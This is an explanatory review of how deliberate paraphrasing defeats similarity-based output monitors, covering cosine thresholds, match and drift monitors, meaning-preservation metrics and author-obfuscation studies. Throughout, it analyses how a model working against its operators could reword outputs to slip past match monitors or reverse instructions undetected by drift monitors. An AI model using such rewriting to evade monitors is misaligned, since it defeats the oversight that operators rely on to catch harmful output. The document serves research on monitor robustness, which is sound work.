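# Deliberate rewriting and the limits of similarity-based output monitors

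## What a similarity-based monitor is and what it means to defeat one

A similarity-based output monitor is a program that compares an AI model's text with a reference text, scores how alike they are, and acts when the score crosses a preset threshold. It is one kind of output monitor, which is any program or model that reads another model's output and passes it, blocks it or sends it for review. Companies that run AI systems use such monitors as a backup to the model's own training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that when a monitor detects something, a company can log it, filter or modify the content, flag the activity, or shut the system down. It also says these safeguards are imperfect, especially against attacks optimised to defeat them. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises a study by the UK government's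 AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews and concludes that present oversight methods rest on foundations likely to erode.

Deliberate rewriting is an optimised attack. A capable language model can word almost any content in many ways, and each wording gets its own score. A person using the model, or a model working against its operators, may therefore find a wording that scores on the side of the threshold they want. The more of the original content such a rewrite can keep, the less useful the monitor is. Almost all the evidence on this comes from research outside AI oversight, on how writers hide their identity, how people disguise copied passages and how search systems find near-duplicates.

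### From a text to a score

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and related texts get nearby lists. A program called an encoder produces the list. Common encoders return 384 or 768 numbers, whether the text is a sentence or a paragraph.

Reimers and Gurevych (2019) built one of the standard encoders in *Sentence-BERT*. They started with BERT, an earlier language model that splits a text into words or pieces of words and computes a list of numbers for each piece. Averaging those lists gives one list for the whole text, but similarity scores based on this average matched human ratings poorly. Across seven sets of rated sentence pairs, their rank correlation with the ratings averaged 0.55, worse than an older method that averages a fixed list for each word. Reimers and Gurevych therefore trained the network further on about a million sentence pairs, each labeled by whether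 the sentences contradict each other, one follows from the other, or neither. The same network embeds both sentences, a small classifier predicts the label from the two embeddings and their difference, and training adjusts the network to improve the predictions. After this training, the average correlation rose to 0.75.

The main advantage of this design is speed. To find the closest pair among 10,000 sentences, a network that processes two sentences together needs about 50 million runs, which took 65 hours on the hardware of the time. Embeddings cut this to about five seconds, because the encoder processes each sentence once and the comparison afterwards is simple arithmetic. But this method never compares the two texts word by word. On a collection of debate arguments, with the test topic kept out of training, Sentence-BERT scored about seven points (out of 100) lower than a BERT network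 that processed both arguments together.

The arithmetic treats each embedding as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows. Cosine similarity is the cosine of that angle:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. A result of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

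The cosine similarity of two embeddings is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Both lengths are 5, since 3² + 4² = 25, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (1, 0), the dot product is 3 and the lengths are 5 and 1, so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. Only direction affects the score, so (6, 8), which is twice as long as (3, 4) but points the same way, gets the same score as (3, 4) against any other embedding.

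A fixed threshold is a cut-off score set in advance and applied to every text. With a cut-off of 0.8, the pair that scored 0.96 counts as similar and the pair that scored 0.6 does not.

What a score of 0.8 means depends on the encoder, though. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six common encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. All six ranked the pairs in roughly the same order as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. But a threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another, because each encoder's scores fall in a different narrow band. Human raters put 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) describes the same problem in a search for duplicated program code, where a score of 0.71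 was a strong match with one small encoder, but a strong match with another required about 0.92. If an operator changes the encoder and keeps the old threshold, the monitor will therefore count different texts as matches.

### Two kinds of error

A monitor's detection rate, also called the true positive rate, is the share it flags of the texts it should flag. Its false positive rate is the share it flags of innocent texts. Suppose a monitor flags anything that resembles a forbidden document, and it scores ten texts for similarity. Five restate the document and score 0.95, 0.90, 0.84, 0.77 and 0.66. The other five are innocent texts on the same subject and score 0.86, 0.74, 0.70, 0.58 and 0.45. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

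| Flag at or above | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 60% |

Lowering the threshold flags more of the forbidden texts but also more of the permitted ones. No threshold classifies every text correctly, because one permitted text scores higher than three of the forbidden ones.

The best threshold depends on which kind of error does more harm. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) chose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is the detection rate minus the false positive rate. In the table, the index peaks at a threshold of 0.75, where it is 0.6. The index gives the two rates equal weight, which is reasonable for comparing research methods but much less reasonable for a monitor that reads a million outputs of which a hundred are bad. At 0.75, that monitor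 would catch about 80 of the hundred and raise some 200,000 false alarms. *More of the same?* (2026), a search for unoriginal passages in scientific papers, had this kind of imbalance and used a threshold of 0.84 to favour precision, the share of flagged items that are correct.

AUROC measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random target text above a random non-target one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ten texts form 25 pairs of one target and one non-target text, and the target text scores higher in 20 of them, giving an AUROC of 0.80. Since only the order of the scores matters, stretching or shifting the whole scale does not change the AUROC. Tacheny's correction for mismatched encoders translates each encoder's scores onto the human rating scale. It therefore makes thresholds comparable but cannot make an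 encoder better at telling two kinds of text apart.

Suppose the five guilty texts are rewritten and each score drops by 0.15, to 0.80, 0.75, 0.69, 0.62 and 0.51. At a cut of 0.80, the detection rate falls from 60% to 20%, which is also the false positive rate. The AUROC falls to 13/25, or 0.52. The operator can get back to 60% detection by lowering the cut to 0.69, but the monitor then flags 60% of the innocent texts too. An AUROC measured on texts that nobody tried to disguise would not show that such a modest shift in scores could reduce a fair detector to near chance.

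### Match, drift and style monitors

A match monitor flags a text that is too close to something on record. A plagiarism checker, for example, compares a student's essay with earlier essays and published pages. Other software uses the same mechanism to merge duplicate documents, or to reuse a stored answer when a new question is close enough to an old one. *More of the same?* used a more careful test than cosine similarity alone. It split papers into chunks and counted two chunks as a match only if they passed the 0.84 cutoff, shared at least six terms, had no author in common and contained no identical run of five words or word pieces. The last condition excludes direct copying and leaves reworded passages.

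A drift monitor fires when a text is too far from an approved reference. A manager does a similar check when she approves a safety notice, asks an assistant to shorten it, and compares the short version with the approved one. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a working monitor of this kind in an agent system, which is software in which a language model carries out tasks in several steps. The monitor compared a rewritten instruction with the original and was supposed to fire if the two no longer amounted to the same instruction. In practice, this meant firing when their cosine similarity was below 0.60.

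A style monitor judges who or what wrote a text by its style. Teachers do this informally when they notice that an essay does not sound like the pupil who handed it in. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, measures features such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of common words. Researchers usually remove most nouns, verbs and adjectives first, so that they do not mistake a shared topic for a shared author. Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used such methods to settle who wrote twelve disputed *Federalist Papers*. Stylometry can be used for attribution, which means picking the author from a list of candidates, or verification, which means deciding whether two texts share an author. Both work for language models as well as for people, if the models have recognisable habits.

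Match and drift monitors usually use the same encoders and cosine similarity, but defeating them requires opposite rewrites. A rewriter has to lower the score while keeping the meaning to get past a match monitor, and change the meaning while keeping the score high to get past a drift monitor.

"Keep it shut until the gauge has fallen" means the same as "Do not open the valve before the pressure drops" but shares hardly any of its words, while "Open the valve before the pressure drops" keeps nearly all of them and reverses the meaning. Frias argues that this asymmetry is built into the language, since negating a sentence takes a word or two while restating it faithfully replaces most of its words. In the texts Frias assembled, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its vocabulary with the original (words in common as a fraction of all the different words in the pair), and a full faithful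 rewrite shared about 6%. One reversal changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96, far above the level at which the guard would have fired.

If cosine similarity depended only on meaning, neither rewrite would work. The more it depends on wording, the easier both become, but an encoder can have one weakness without the other. An encoder that gives paraphrases high scores makes a good match monitor, but it may be no better than any other at detecting a missing "not". Success against one kind of monitor is therefore weak evidence about the other. The damage to match and style monitors is measured by how much content survives the rewrite, and the damage to drift monitors by how much content can change without triggering an alarm.

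### Safe, sound and sensible

PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text forensics, held a contest in author masking from 2016 to 2018. Each entry was a program that received a document, along with other texts by the same author, and had to paraphrase the document so that its style no longer matched. The program returned a list that set each original passage, of no more than about 50 words, beside its replacement. Potthast, Hagen and Stein (2016), in *Author Obfuscation*, proposed judging such software by three tests:

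- It is safe if a forensic analysis of the rewritten text does not reveal the original author. The organisers measured this by running four automatic authorship verifiers, one of them the best performer in their 2015 competition.
- It is sound if original and rewrite stand in a relation of textual entailment, which means roughly that a reader who accepts one as true would accept the other.
- It is sensible if the rewritten text is inconspicuous.

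Participants reviewed samples of the output by hand to assess soundness and sensibleness. A program can do well on one test and badly on the others, and in practice, programs that defeated several verifiers tended to produce rather unreadable prose.

The tests carry over to a model's output as unflagged, same content, and inconspicuous to a reader. Each needs some tightening on the way.

A text is only ever unflagged by a particular monitor at a particular threshold, so one that gets past four verifiers may still be flagged by a fifth. Much also depends on what the rewriter knows. At one extreme, the rewriter can test drafts on the monitor itself. At the other, the rewriter knows neither how the monitor works nor what data went into it. Much of the research on automatic methods assumes the first situation, which makes rewriters look more successful than they would be with less access.

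Checking only that the original entails the rewrite is a weak test of whether the content was preserved. "The pump failed at noon on Tuesday" entails "the pump failed", so a rewrite could drop the time and the day and still pass. When the details make a text dangerous or useful, a fair test must check whether each version entails the other.

Inconspicuousness matters because a person or a second, more compute-intensive check often follows the automatic one. A garbled text may score below a cosine threshold but still draw the attention of whoever reads it next.

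A rewrite defeats the monitor only if it passes all three tests at once, and separate averages for each test may not show how many rewrites do. If 80% of rewrites go unflagged and 80% keep their content, the share that does both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. A study that measured the two rates on different samples could not narrow that range.

### Trusted monitors and borrowed evidence

A trusted monitor is a model that checks a stronger one and that its operators judge unlikely to act against them, usually because it is less capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes humans and relatively trusted weaker systems overseeing smarter systems that nobody has reason to trust yet. An encoder with a threshold is about the weakest such monitor, and the stronger model may be able to word a text in far more ways than the encoder's training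 covered.

Much of the evidence on what deliberate rewriting can do comes from authorship studies, which apply only partly to similarity-based monitors. In these studies, style changes while meaning is kept fixed as far as possible, so they directly test monitors that compare style. A rewrite succeeds if a verifier no longer links the text to its author and reviewers agree that the content is intact. The same rewrite may not defeat a monitor that compares meaning, because encoder training is meant to give paraphrases similar embeddings. Even a rewrite that completely hides its author may barely change its cosine similarity to the original.

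Authorship experiments do provide evidence of how much a rewriter can change the wording of a text before the text starts to lose content. This evidence is relevant to match monitors to the extent that their scores depend on wording, and Frias's study drug example is a reason to think that some do. It is barely relevant to drift monitors, because nobody in an authorship experiment is trying to change what the text means.

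## How studies measure whether meaning survived a rewrite

Few rewrites keep the meaning of a text exactly, so researchers usually ask for a quasi-paraphrase, a text that conveys approximately the same meaning in different words. Krishna, Song and colleagues adopted this standard for DIPPER, their language model that rewrites whole paragraphs, in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). How much the meaning may change depends on the measure a study uses and the cut-off it sets.

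### Embedding similarity and the P-SP cut-off

A common measure is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the original and the rewrite. *StyleRemix* (2024), a study of authorship obfuscation (rewriting a text so that its author is harder to identify), computes this similarity with Sentence-BERT. It then multiplies the similarity by a grammar score and by the drop in an authorship classifier's accuracy to get one overall score. A rewrite that loses content can therefore score the same as one that keeps it, if it hides the author better.

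Krishna and colleagues used a different encoder, P-SP, which Wieting, Gimpel and colleagues (2021) describe in *Paraphrastic Representations at Scale*. P-SP splits a text into words and pieces of words, looks up a fixed list of numbers for each, and averages the lists into one embedding. Wieting and colleagues trained the lists on 25.85 million pairs of English paraphrases. Training pushes each sentence's cosine with its paraphrase at least 0.4 above its cosine with the most similar unrelated sentence in a large batch. P-SP matched human similarity ratings better than Sentence-BERT in all five years of a standard test. But averaging discards word order, so "the guard struck the prisoner" and "the prisoner struck the guard" get the same embedding and a cosine of 1.

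To choose a cut-off, Krishna and colleagues scored pairs of paragraphs from a collection of foreign novels that each have several English translations, matched paragraph by paragraph. Two translations of the same paragraph scored 0.76 on average, and two random paragraphs from the same book scored 0.09. They counted a rewrite as approximately preserving meaning if it scored above 0.76.

The wide gap shows that P-SP can distinguish a paraphrase from a passage that merely shares its setting and characters. It doesn't show that P-SP can distinguish a faithful rewrite from one with a wrong date, because random paragraphs have almost no content in common, while a slightly damaged rewrite keeps nearly all of it. The cut-off is also oddly strict, because it sits at the middle of the human scores and roughly half of the human translations would fail it.

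By this test, between 88% and 99% of DIPPER's rewrites in the main experiments kept their meaning. Krishna and colleagues also paid three English teachers or editors to rate 60 rewrites against their originals on a five-point scale. DIPPER has a setting that controls how much of the wording changes, and the raters saw 20 rewrites at each of three levels of that setting. The P-SP column below covers DIPPER's rewrites of Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT2-XL, an early language model.

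| Wording change requested | Above the P-SP cut-off | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.2% | 95.0% | 63.3% |
| 40% | 98.4% | 78.3% | 45.0% |
| 60% | 96.9% | 70.0% | 28.3% |

As the wording changed more, the share of rewrites that passed the P-SP test barely changed, while the share with the top human rating fell by more than half. A rating of 4 meant that the rewrite kept most of the information but changed some minor factual details, which could be enough to make a recipe or a set of instructions wrong. Raters noted that DIPPER replaced invented names and dropped content, in some cases changing the meaning significantly. Twenty rewrites per level is a small sample, though, and all three raters gave the same rating for only 28% of the pairs.

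### Comparing texts piece by piece

Older measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that two texts share. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic text evaluation, notes their limits when a text departs from the reference but is still accurate, as a good rewrite does. BERTScore also counts near matches. It uses a language model to compute an embedding for each word piece in its context, pairs each piece with the most similar piece in the other text, and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs in both directions.

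In a long text, one wrong word barely changes that average. Even in a single sentence, the score can stay high when the meaning changes a lot. *What Makes a Good Paraphrase* (Moskvina, Kotnis and colleagues, 2023) compared automatic scores with linguists' ratings of German news sentences. In one pair, the first sentence put some damage at several hundred euros and the second at a million. The pair got a BERTScore of 0.83, but the linguists rated its similarity of content at 0.10 out of 1. They gave 0.90 to another pair with a slightly lower BERTScore of 0.81.

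Entailment models process both texts together and label the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The label is easier to interpret than a cosine, but the right label is not always clear. Mu (2022), in *Similarity between Units of Natural Language*, points out that researchers disagree about how strong an inference must be and whether it may rest on what a sentence implies as well as what it literally states. Entailment models can also rely on shared words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, cite an earlier diagnostic test, HANS, in which strong models failed once word overlap stopped being a reliable clue. A model with this weakness might accept that "the nurse who called the driver left" entails "the driver left", because the second sentence appears word for word in the first.

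AlignScore extends this approach to long documents. As *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) explains, it splits the source into chunks of about 350 word pieces and the text under test into sentences. A trained model estimates how well each chunk supports each sentence. The final score is

average over the sentences of (the highest support from any chunk)

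MiniCheck is another small model that decides whether a document supports a sentence. As with entailment, researchers have to run either model in both directions to catch omissions as well as additions. Averaging the sentence scores can hide an isolated error. If 19 sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.05, the average is 0.93. Reporting the lowest score beside the average would reveal the error.

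Question answering is a more direct test. A program writes questions about the original, answers them from the original and from the rewrite, and compares the answers. *A Multifaceted Framework to Evaluate Evasion, Content Preservation, and Misattribution* (Altakrori, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) applied one such program, QuestEval, to four methods of authorship obfuscation. One translated the text through other languages and back into English. Another, Mutant-X, replaced single words with words that had similar embeddings.

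The two kinds of measure ranked these methods in opposite orders. Of the four, Mutant-X had the highest BERTScore (0.976) and the lowest QuestEval score (0.555), while back-translation had the lowest BERTScore (0.958) and the highest QuestEval score (0.620). Altakrori and colleagues read some of the sentences and agreed with QuestEval's ranking, because back-translation had rephrased them while keeping the content. Their example of an obfuscated sentence changes "The decision caused the team a big loss" to "The advice caused the team a huge loss", which keeps most of the words but changes what caused the loss.

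QuestEval's scores are hard to interpret on their own because even unchanged text scored only 0.678. Relative to that practical maximum, back-translation scored about 91% and Mutant-X about 82%. Each figure is based on roughly 42 sentences, and no independent raters checked the result. A practical advantage of QuestEval is that a question that can't be answered from the rewrite shows which fact is missing.

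Some studies instead measure whether the rewritten text is still useful for a practical task. *TAROT* (2024), another obfuscation study, trains a classifier for such a task on each dataset and measures how much worse it does on the rewritten texts. This works if only the task matters. But if the task were to separate favourable product reviews from unfavourable ones, a rewrite could drop every detail about the product and still score well.

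### How well the measures agree with people

In *Style-transfer and Paraphrase*, Yamshchikov, Shibaev and colleagues (2020) tested 13 measures on 14,000 sentence pairs. At least three people rated each pair for similarity of meaning, from 1 to 5. The pairs came from 14 sets, half of them paraphrases or rewrites and half random pairings. At a minimum, a measure had to score the random sets below the others. Cosine similarity based on two older kinds of word embedding failed this test. The best measure was Word Mover's Distance, which adds up how far the words of one text have to move, in embedding space, to become the words of the other. None of the 13 matched the human ratings closely enough for the researchers to recommend it without reservation.

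In their results, people gave an average rating of 3.83 to rewrites that changed only a sentence's politeness and 2.68 to restaurant reviews rewritten to express the opposite opinion, but both sets scored 0.92 on BERTScore. BERTScore's scale is also narrow, with random pairs averaging between 0.82 and 0.85. A study that reports a BERTScore of 0.85 as high similarity may therefore be describing unrelated texts.

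In *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that BERTScore's correlation with human ratings of English paraphrases was at most 0.49, and that BLEU's was slightly negative. But the raters were judging overall quality, and a good paraphrase has to change the wording as well as keep the meaning. When Shen and colleagues compared rewrites whose wording differed from the source by about the same amount but whose meanings clearly differed, BERTScore's correlation rose to 0.785. This second test was easy because they had used another embedding model to select pairs with clear differences in meaning.

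They also sorted the rewrites into four equal groups by how far the wording had moved from the source, and found that the measures agreed with human judgments much less in the most distant group. Deliberate rewriting aims to produce texts like these, so the measures are least reliable on the texts that matter most in a study of evasion.

The likely cause is that supposedly semantic scores still depend on wording. Mu tested similarity measures on 536 pairs of wordy sentences and concise revisions with the same meaning, and found that the measures captured shared wording more often than precise meaning. Rizwan and colleagues tested newer models on a sentence, a faithful paraphrase, and a distractor that shared most of the sentence's words but differed in meaning. A model passed if it scored the sentence and its paraphrase as closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Two recent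 embedding models with 8 and 12 billion parameters were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person or thing, but did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

Rizwan and colleagues then asked a language model to write texts that reused a document's words without summarising it. For 64% of documents, these texts got a BERTScore at least as high as the true summary's. With BARTScore, which uses a language model's probabilities instead of matching embeddings, the figure was 20%. A measure with this bias gives scores that are too low for faithful rewrites in new words and too high for rewrites that keep the old words but distort the meaning. The most familiar examples of such distortion are errors in negation and quantity.

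In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) used model-written paraphrases to test encoders. They had Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, reword the texts in 20 benchmark datasets, then reran the benchmarks. Human raters compared 400 paraphrases in eight languages with their originals and gave them an average of 4.05 on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 4.43 in Arabic but only 3.34 in Hausa, where 13% of pairs got a zero. Benchmark scores, averaged over the encoders, fell on 18 of the 20 datasets. The mean drop was 2.7 points out of 100 in English and 1.2 in the multilingual tests. Scores fell by more than 10 points on one set of short English sentences but rose slightly on a set of news articles averaging 461 words.

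Frank and Afli attribute the drops mainly to encoders' reliance on particular words. Some of the drop may be legitimate, though, because with an average of 4.05, some paraphrases could have changed the meaning, and an encoder should reflect such changes. The drop was larger in English, where only language models had checked the paraphrases. The benchmarks measure how well an encoder sorts and ranks texts, not the cosine between each paraphrase and its original, so an operator cannot use the results to work out how many paraphrases would fall below a fixed threshold. The results do suggest that rewording disturbs embeddings of long texts less than those of short ones.

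### When the monitor and the evaluator use the same score

These weaknesses become more serious when the monitor under test is itself a similarity score. Suppose a match monitor flags a rewrite whose similarity *s* to the original is at least *T*, and a researcher uses the same encoder to decide that the meaning survived if *s* is at least *c*. A successful evasion then has to satisfy

c ≤ s < T

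If *c* is the P-SP value of 0.76 and the monitor's threshold is 0.70, no score is both high enough to count as preserving meaning and low enough to get past the monitor. The study will find that no rewrite got past the monitor with its meaning intact, however good the rewrites are. If the threshold is 0.85, only rewrites that score between 0.76 and 0.85 can count as successes. A faithful paraphrase that shares almost no words with its source may score 0.6, and the study will record it as a loss of meaning even if every reader would accept it.

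With a drift monitor, the same mistake hides a different kind of failure. The monitor passes a text because its score is high, and the evaluator takes that score as proof that the text is faithful. If an instruction keeps the original's words but reverses its meaning, the evaluator counts the monitor's decision to pass it as correct. Circular evaluation therefore makes both kinds of monitor look better than they are.

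Krishna and colleagues used the same encoder, P-SP, first to judge whether rewrites kept their meaning and later to detect them. P-SP was a reasonable judge of meaning in their first attacks because none of the detectors they attacked used it. They then proposed a defence that searches a record of the model's earlier outputs for a close match, and P-SP was one of the two search methods they tried. Nearly all of DIPPER's rewrites had already scored above 0.76 on P-SP, and DIPPER was not designed to lower that score, so the experiment could not show how P-SP search would handle faithful rewrites that P-SP scores low. The other search method, BM25, matches words and so provides a partly independent check.

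A similarity score can also favour a rewriter that chooses its words using a similar measure. Mutant-X chooses replacement words by their embeddings, which BERTScore also compares, so a high BERTScore is partly a result of how Mutant-X works. Shen and colleagues avoided a similar problem by selecting their test pairs with a different model's similarity score, because using BERTScore would have biased the test in its favour.

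Switching to another encoder reduces the circularity but does not remove it, since encoders tend to reward shared wording. Entailment and alignment models differ more from a cosine monitor because they process the two texts together, but they are not fully independent of it. Sentence-BERT was trained on entailment labels, and AlignScore's training data include paraphrase and similarity ratings. Question answering is more independent, but its scores are noisy and it misses changes that none of the generated questions cover. A language model can also act as the judge, but in Frank and Afli's tests, the judges' average correlation with human ratings fell from above 0.80 for sentences under ten words to 0.64 for those of 20 words or more. For computer code, running a program's tests gives a nearly exact measure, but ordinary prose has no equivalent.

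Human rating avoids the circularity. It is rare, but inexpensive for short texts. Frank and Afli paid $0.25 per sentence pair, so two ratings each for 1,000 pairs would cost $500. Paragraphs take longer (Krishna and colleagues allowed up to two minutes each), and technical material needs raters who know the subject. If 5% of rewrites get past a monitor, a random sample of 60 will contain about three of them, too few to show how much meaning successful evasions keep. Raters should therefore judge the rewrites that got past the monitor, including those that an automatic score would have thrown out.

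## Experiments on hiding a human author's style

Stylometry research used to assume that writers do not disguise their style. In *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) tested what happens when writers do.

### People disguising their own writing

Brennan and colleagues recruited 45 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person submitted at least 6,500 words of formal writing, such as essays and reports, and then wrote two new passages of about 500 words. In one, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their usual style, with no advice on how to do it. In the other, they described their day in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, after reading an extract from *The Road*. The task took about an hour and paid up to five dollars.

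Three identifiers learned each person's style from the older writing, then picked the author of each new passage from 5 to 40 candidates. The most accurate one used 557 features, of which 403 were function words (common words such as "the" and "of" that reveal little about the topic). The best accuracy was over 95% on ordinary writing but fell to chance on disguised passages. The imitations passed for McCarthy's work up to 67% of the time, depending on the identifier.

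Disguise probably doesn't explain all of that fall. The researchers had trained the identifiers on essays and reports, and a description of a neighbourhood is a different kind of text. The test on ordinary writing was also easy, because the researchers had cut each person's documents into 500-word pieces and could have trained an identifier on one piece of an essay and tested it on another.

*Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) added the control group that the original lacked. New participants all described their neighbourhood and were randomly assigned to write normally, hide their style or imitate McCarthy. Each group had only 17 to 27 people. With ten candidate authors, both kinds of disguise reduced attribution accuracy to about 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. Disguise does work, but according to the replication, the original experiment overstated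 its effect.

Neither experiment can show how much meaning is lost when writers disguise their style, because the participants wrote new passages and had no original to preserve. Someone describing their own street can leave out whatever is awkward to express in an unfamiliar style, which isn't an option when rewriting an existing text. A 2014 study by Almishari and colleagues, which the replication cites, is a closer parallel to rewriting because paid workers reworded texts they were given. Their versions hid the author better than machine translation did and kept more of the meaning.

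Brennan and colleagues also tried machine translation, using Google's and Microsoft's services to translate ordinary passages into German, Japanese or both, and then back into English. This back-translation reduced the accuracy of authorship attribution only slightly and often changed the meaning of the passages.

### Rule-based programs at PAN

The programs in PAN's author-masking contests did have to preserve an existing text. Potthast, Schremmer and colleagues, in *Overview of the Author Obfuscation Task at PAN 2018*, compared all seven entries from 2016 to 2018 by running their output past 44 authorship verifiers from earlier PAN contests. A program earned points each time a verifier correctly recognised the author of the original but not of the rewrite:

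points = importance of the verifier × unambiguity of the text

The newer scoring method gives more weight to accurate verifiers. A verifier that guesses gets no weight, and one that makes the same mistakes as others gets less than one that works differently. A text counts as unambiguous if many good verifiers identify its author before the rewrite. A rewriting program loses points if its rewrite leads a verifier to the right answer after it was wrong about the original. The older method did not weight verifiers, so changing one of a poor verifier's two correct answers counted as much as changing half of a good verifier's correct answers.

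The safest program, a 2017 entry by Castro and colleagues, earned about 43% of the points available. A text that fools only 20 of the 44 verifiers still earns points, so this score is not the percentage of authors the program hid.

One person read three rewritten texts from each program. The reader gave the safest program a fairly good readability grade, between 2 and 3 on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (fail), but judged that its rewrites did not keep the original meaning. Three other programs also failed to keep the meaning, and their readability grades were 4, 4 and 5. The remaining three kept the meaning better, mainly because they changed less. The grades are rough, since they come from one reader and three texts per program, but no program was both safe and accurate.

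An entry by Kocher and Savoy used 20 rules, such as expanding or introducing contractions and replacing "very good" with "excellent". It left most of the wording alone, so the text stayed readable, but Potthast and colleagues describe it as the least safe. Another entry, by Rahgouy and colleagues, split and joined sentences and replaced words with others that had similar embeddings. Some of its passages read very well, but others meant nearly the opposite of the original. This can happen because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts, which can give them similar embeddings.

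An author's style consists of many small habits spread over the whole text, so a program has to make many edits to hide it. If the program applies rules that mostly ignore the rest of the sentence, every edit may introduce an error. If each edit independently has a 5% chance of damaging the meaning, five edits have a 23% chance of causing at least one error, and forty have an 87% chance. Such a program can hide the style better only by risking more damage to the meaning. A rewriter that takes the whole sentence into account could make forty changes with far fewer errors.

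Even the 43% may be generous, because the 44 verifiers did not allow for the possibility that someone had altered the text.

### Testing against stronger identifiers

Altakrori and colleagues argued that weak tests had made rewriting programs look better than they were. For example, Mutant-X replaces words until a classifier misidentifies the author, and earlier work had measured its success with that same classifier. Altakrori and colleagues instead used an identifier that hides uncommon words, to reduce the influence of topic, and counts short sequences of characters in the remaining text. They tested it on ordinary writing from participants in Brennan and colleagues' study and on Reuters news stories.

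The table shows the identifier's accuracy as a percentage. BERT substitution masks random words and has a language model fill the gaps. Heuristic search looks for the smallest set of edits that would make a text resemble a target author's writing.

| Method | Volunteers' writing, 5 authors | Volunteers' writing, 10 authors | Reuters, 5 authors | Reuters, 10 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.4 | 77.6 | 76.0 | 67.3 |
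| Back-translation | 84.0 | 64.2 | 73.3 | 65.3 |
| Mutant-X | 86.4 | 73.6 | 74.7 | 66.7 |
| Heuristic search | 93.5 | 71.1 | 72.0 | 64.0 |
| BERT substitution | 91.5 | 78.4 | 76.0 | 67.3 |

Back-translation hid the volunteers' identities best and came second on the news stories, though no method lowered the accuracy of author identification on those stories by more than four points. It also kept the most content, as measured by QuestEval, which uses question answering. Back-translation wasn't designed to hide authors, but it did much better here than in the first experiment, possibly because translation software had improved greatly since 2012.

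The result also depends on what the identifier counts. With five of the volunteers as candidates, back-translation (translating a text into another language and back) reduced the accuracy of an identifier based on sequences of parts of speech from 90.0% to 67.3%. An identifier that counted sequences of actual words was 96.4% accurate both before and after. Back-translation changes a text's grammar but keeps much of its vocabulary, which reflects the subject as well as the author, so a rewrite can hide an author's style while leaving the subject recognizable.

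Altakrori and colleagues also measured how evenly the identifier spread its probability over the candidates, from 0 (all on one candidate) to 100 (equal for every candidate). With the same five candidates, this figure rose from 73.9 to 82.3 after back-translation. After Mutant-X it fell slightly, to 72.6, even though the identifier gave more wrong answers. An operator could therefore catch some back-translated texts by sending low-confidence cases to a human reader, but this would not work against Mutant-X.

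### Paraphrasing with language models

By 2024, researchers were using language models for the rewriting. JAMDEC restricts the words that a small language model can choose as it generates the new version. StyleRemix trains small add-on modules that each change one aspect of style, such as formality, length or directness, and combines them to suit the author. Both systems can rephrase whole sentences, which the rules at PAN could not do reliably.

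A general-purpose model can also hide an author's style when given only an instruction to do so. Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025), in *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, tested this on 25 people, each with hundreds of texts or more: ten film reviewers, ten reviewers of restaurants and other businesses, and five bloggers. They trained a separate verifier for each person, then asked GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to paraphrase that person's test texts to hide the author while keeping the meaning.

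Shokri and colleagues report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when both the detection rate and precision are high. Their best verifiers, built on BERT, averaged 0.94 on the original texts, 0.63 on GPT-4's rewrites and 0.50 on LLaMA-3.1's. A simpler verifier based on stylistic features fell from 0.90 on the originals to 0.54 and 0.41, respectively, on the rewrites.

Few of the 25 authors were anywhere near the average, however. Counting them by the BERT verifier's score after the rewrite gives this:

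| F1 after rewriting | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 or lower | 8 authors | 6 authors |
| 0.21 to 0.62 | 3 authors | 3 authors |
| 0.63 or higher | 14 authors | 16 authors |

The rewrites hid some people almost completely and left most of the others easy to recognise. A statistical test for separate groups supports this split for LLaMA-3.1 (p = 0.000 with the simpler verifier and 0.050 with BERT) but not for GPT-4. With only 25 authors, the test could easily miss a real split.

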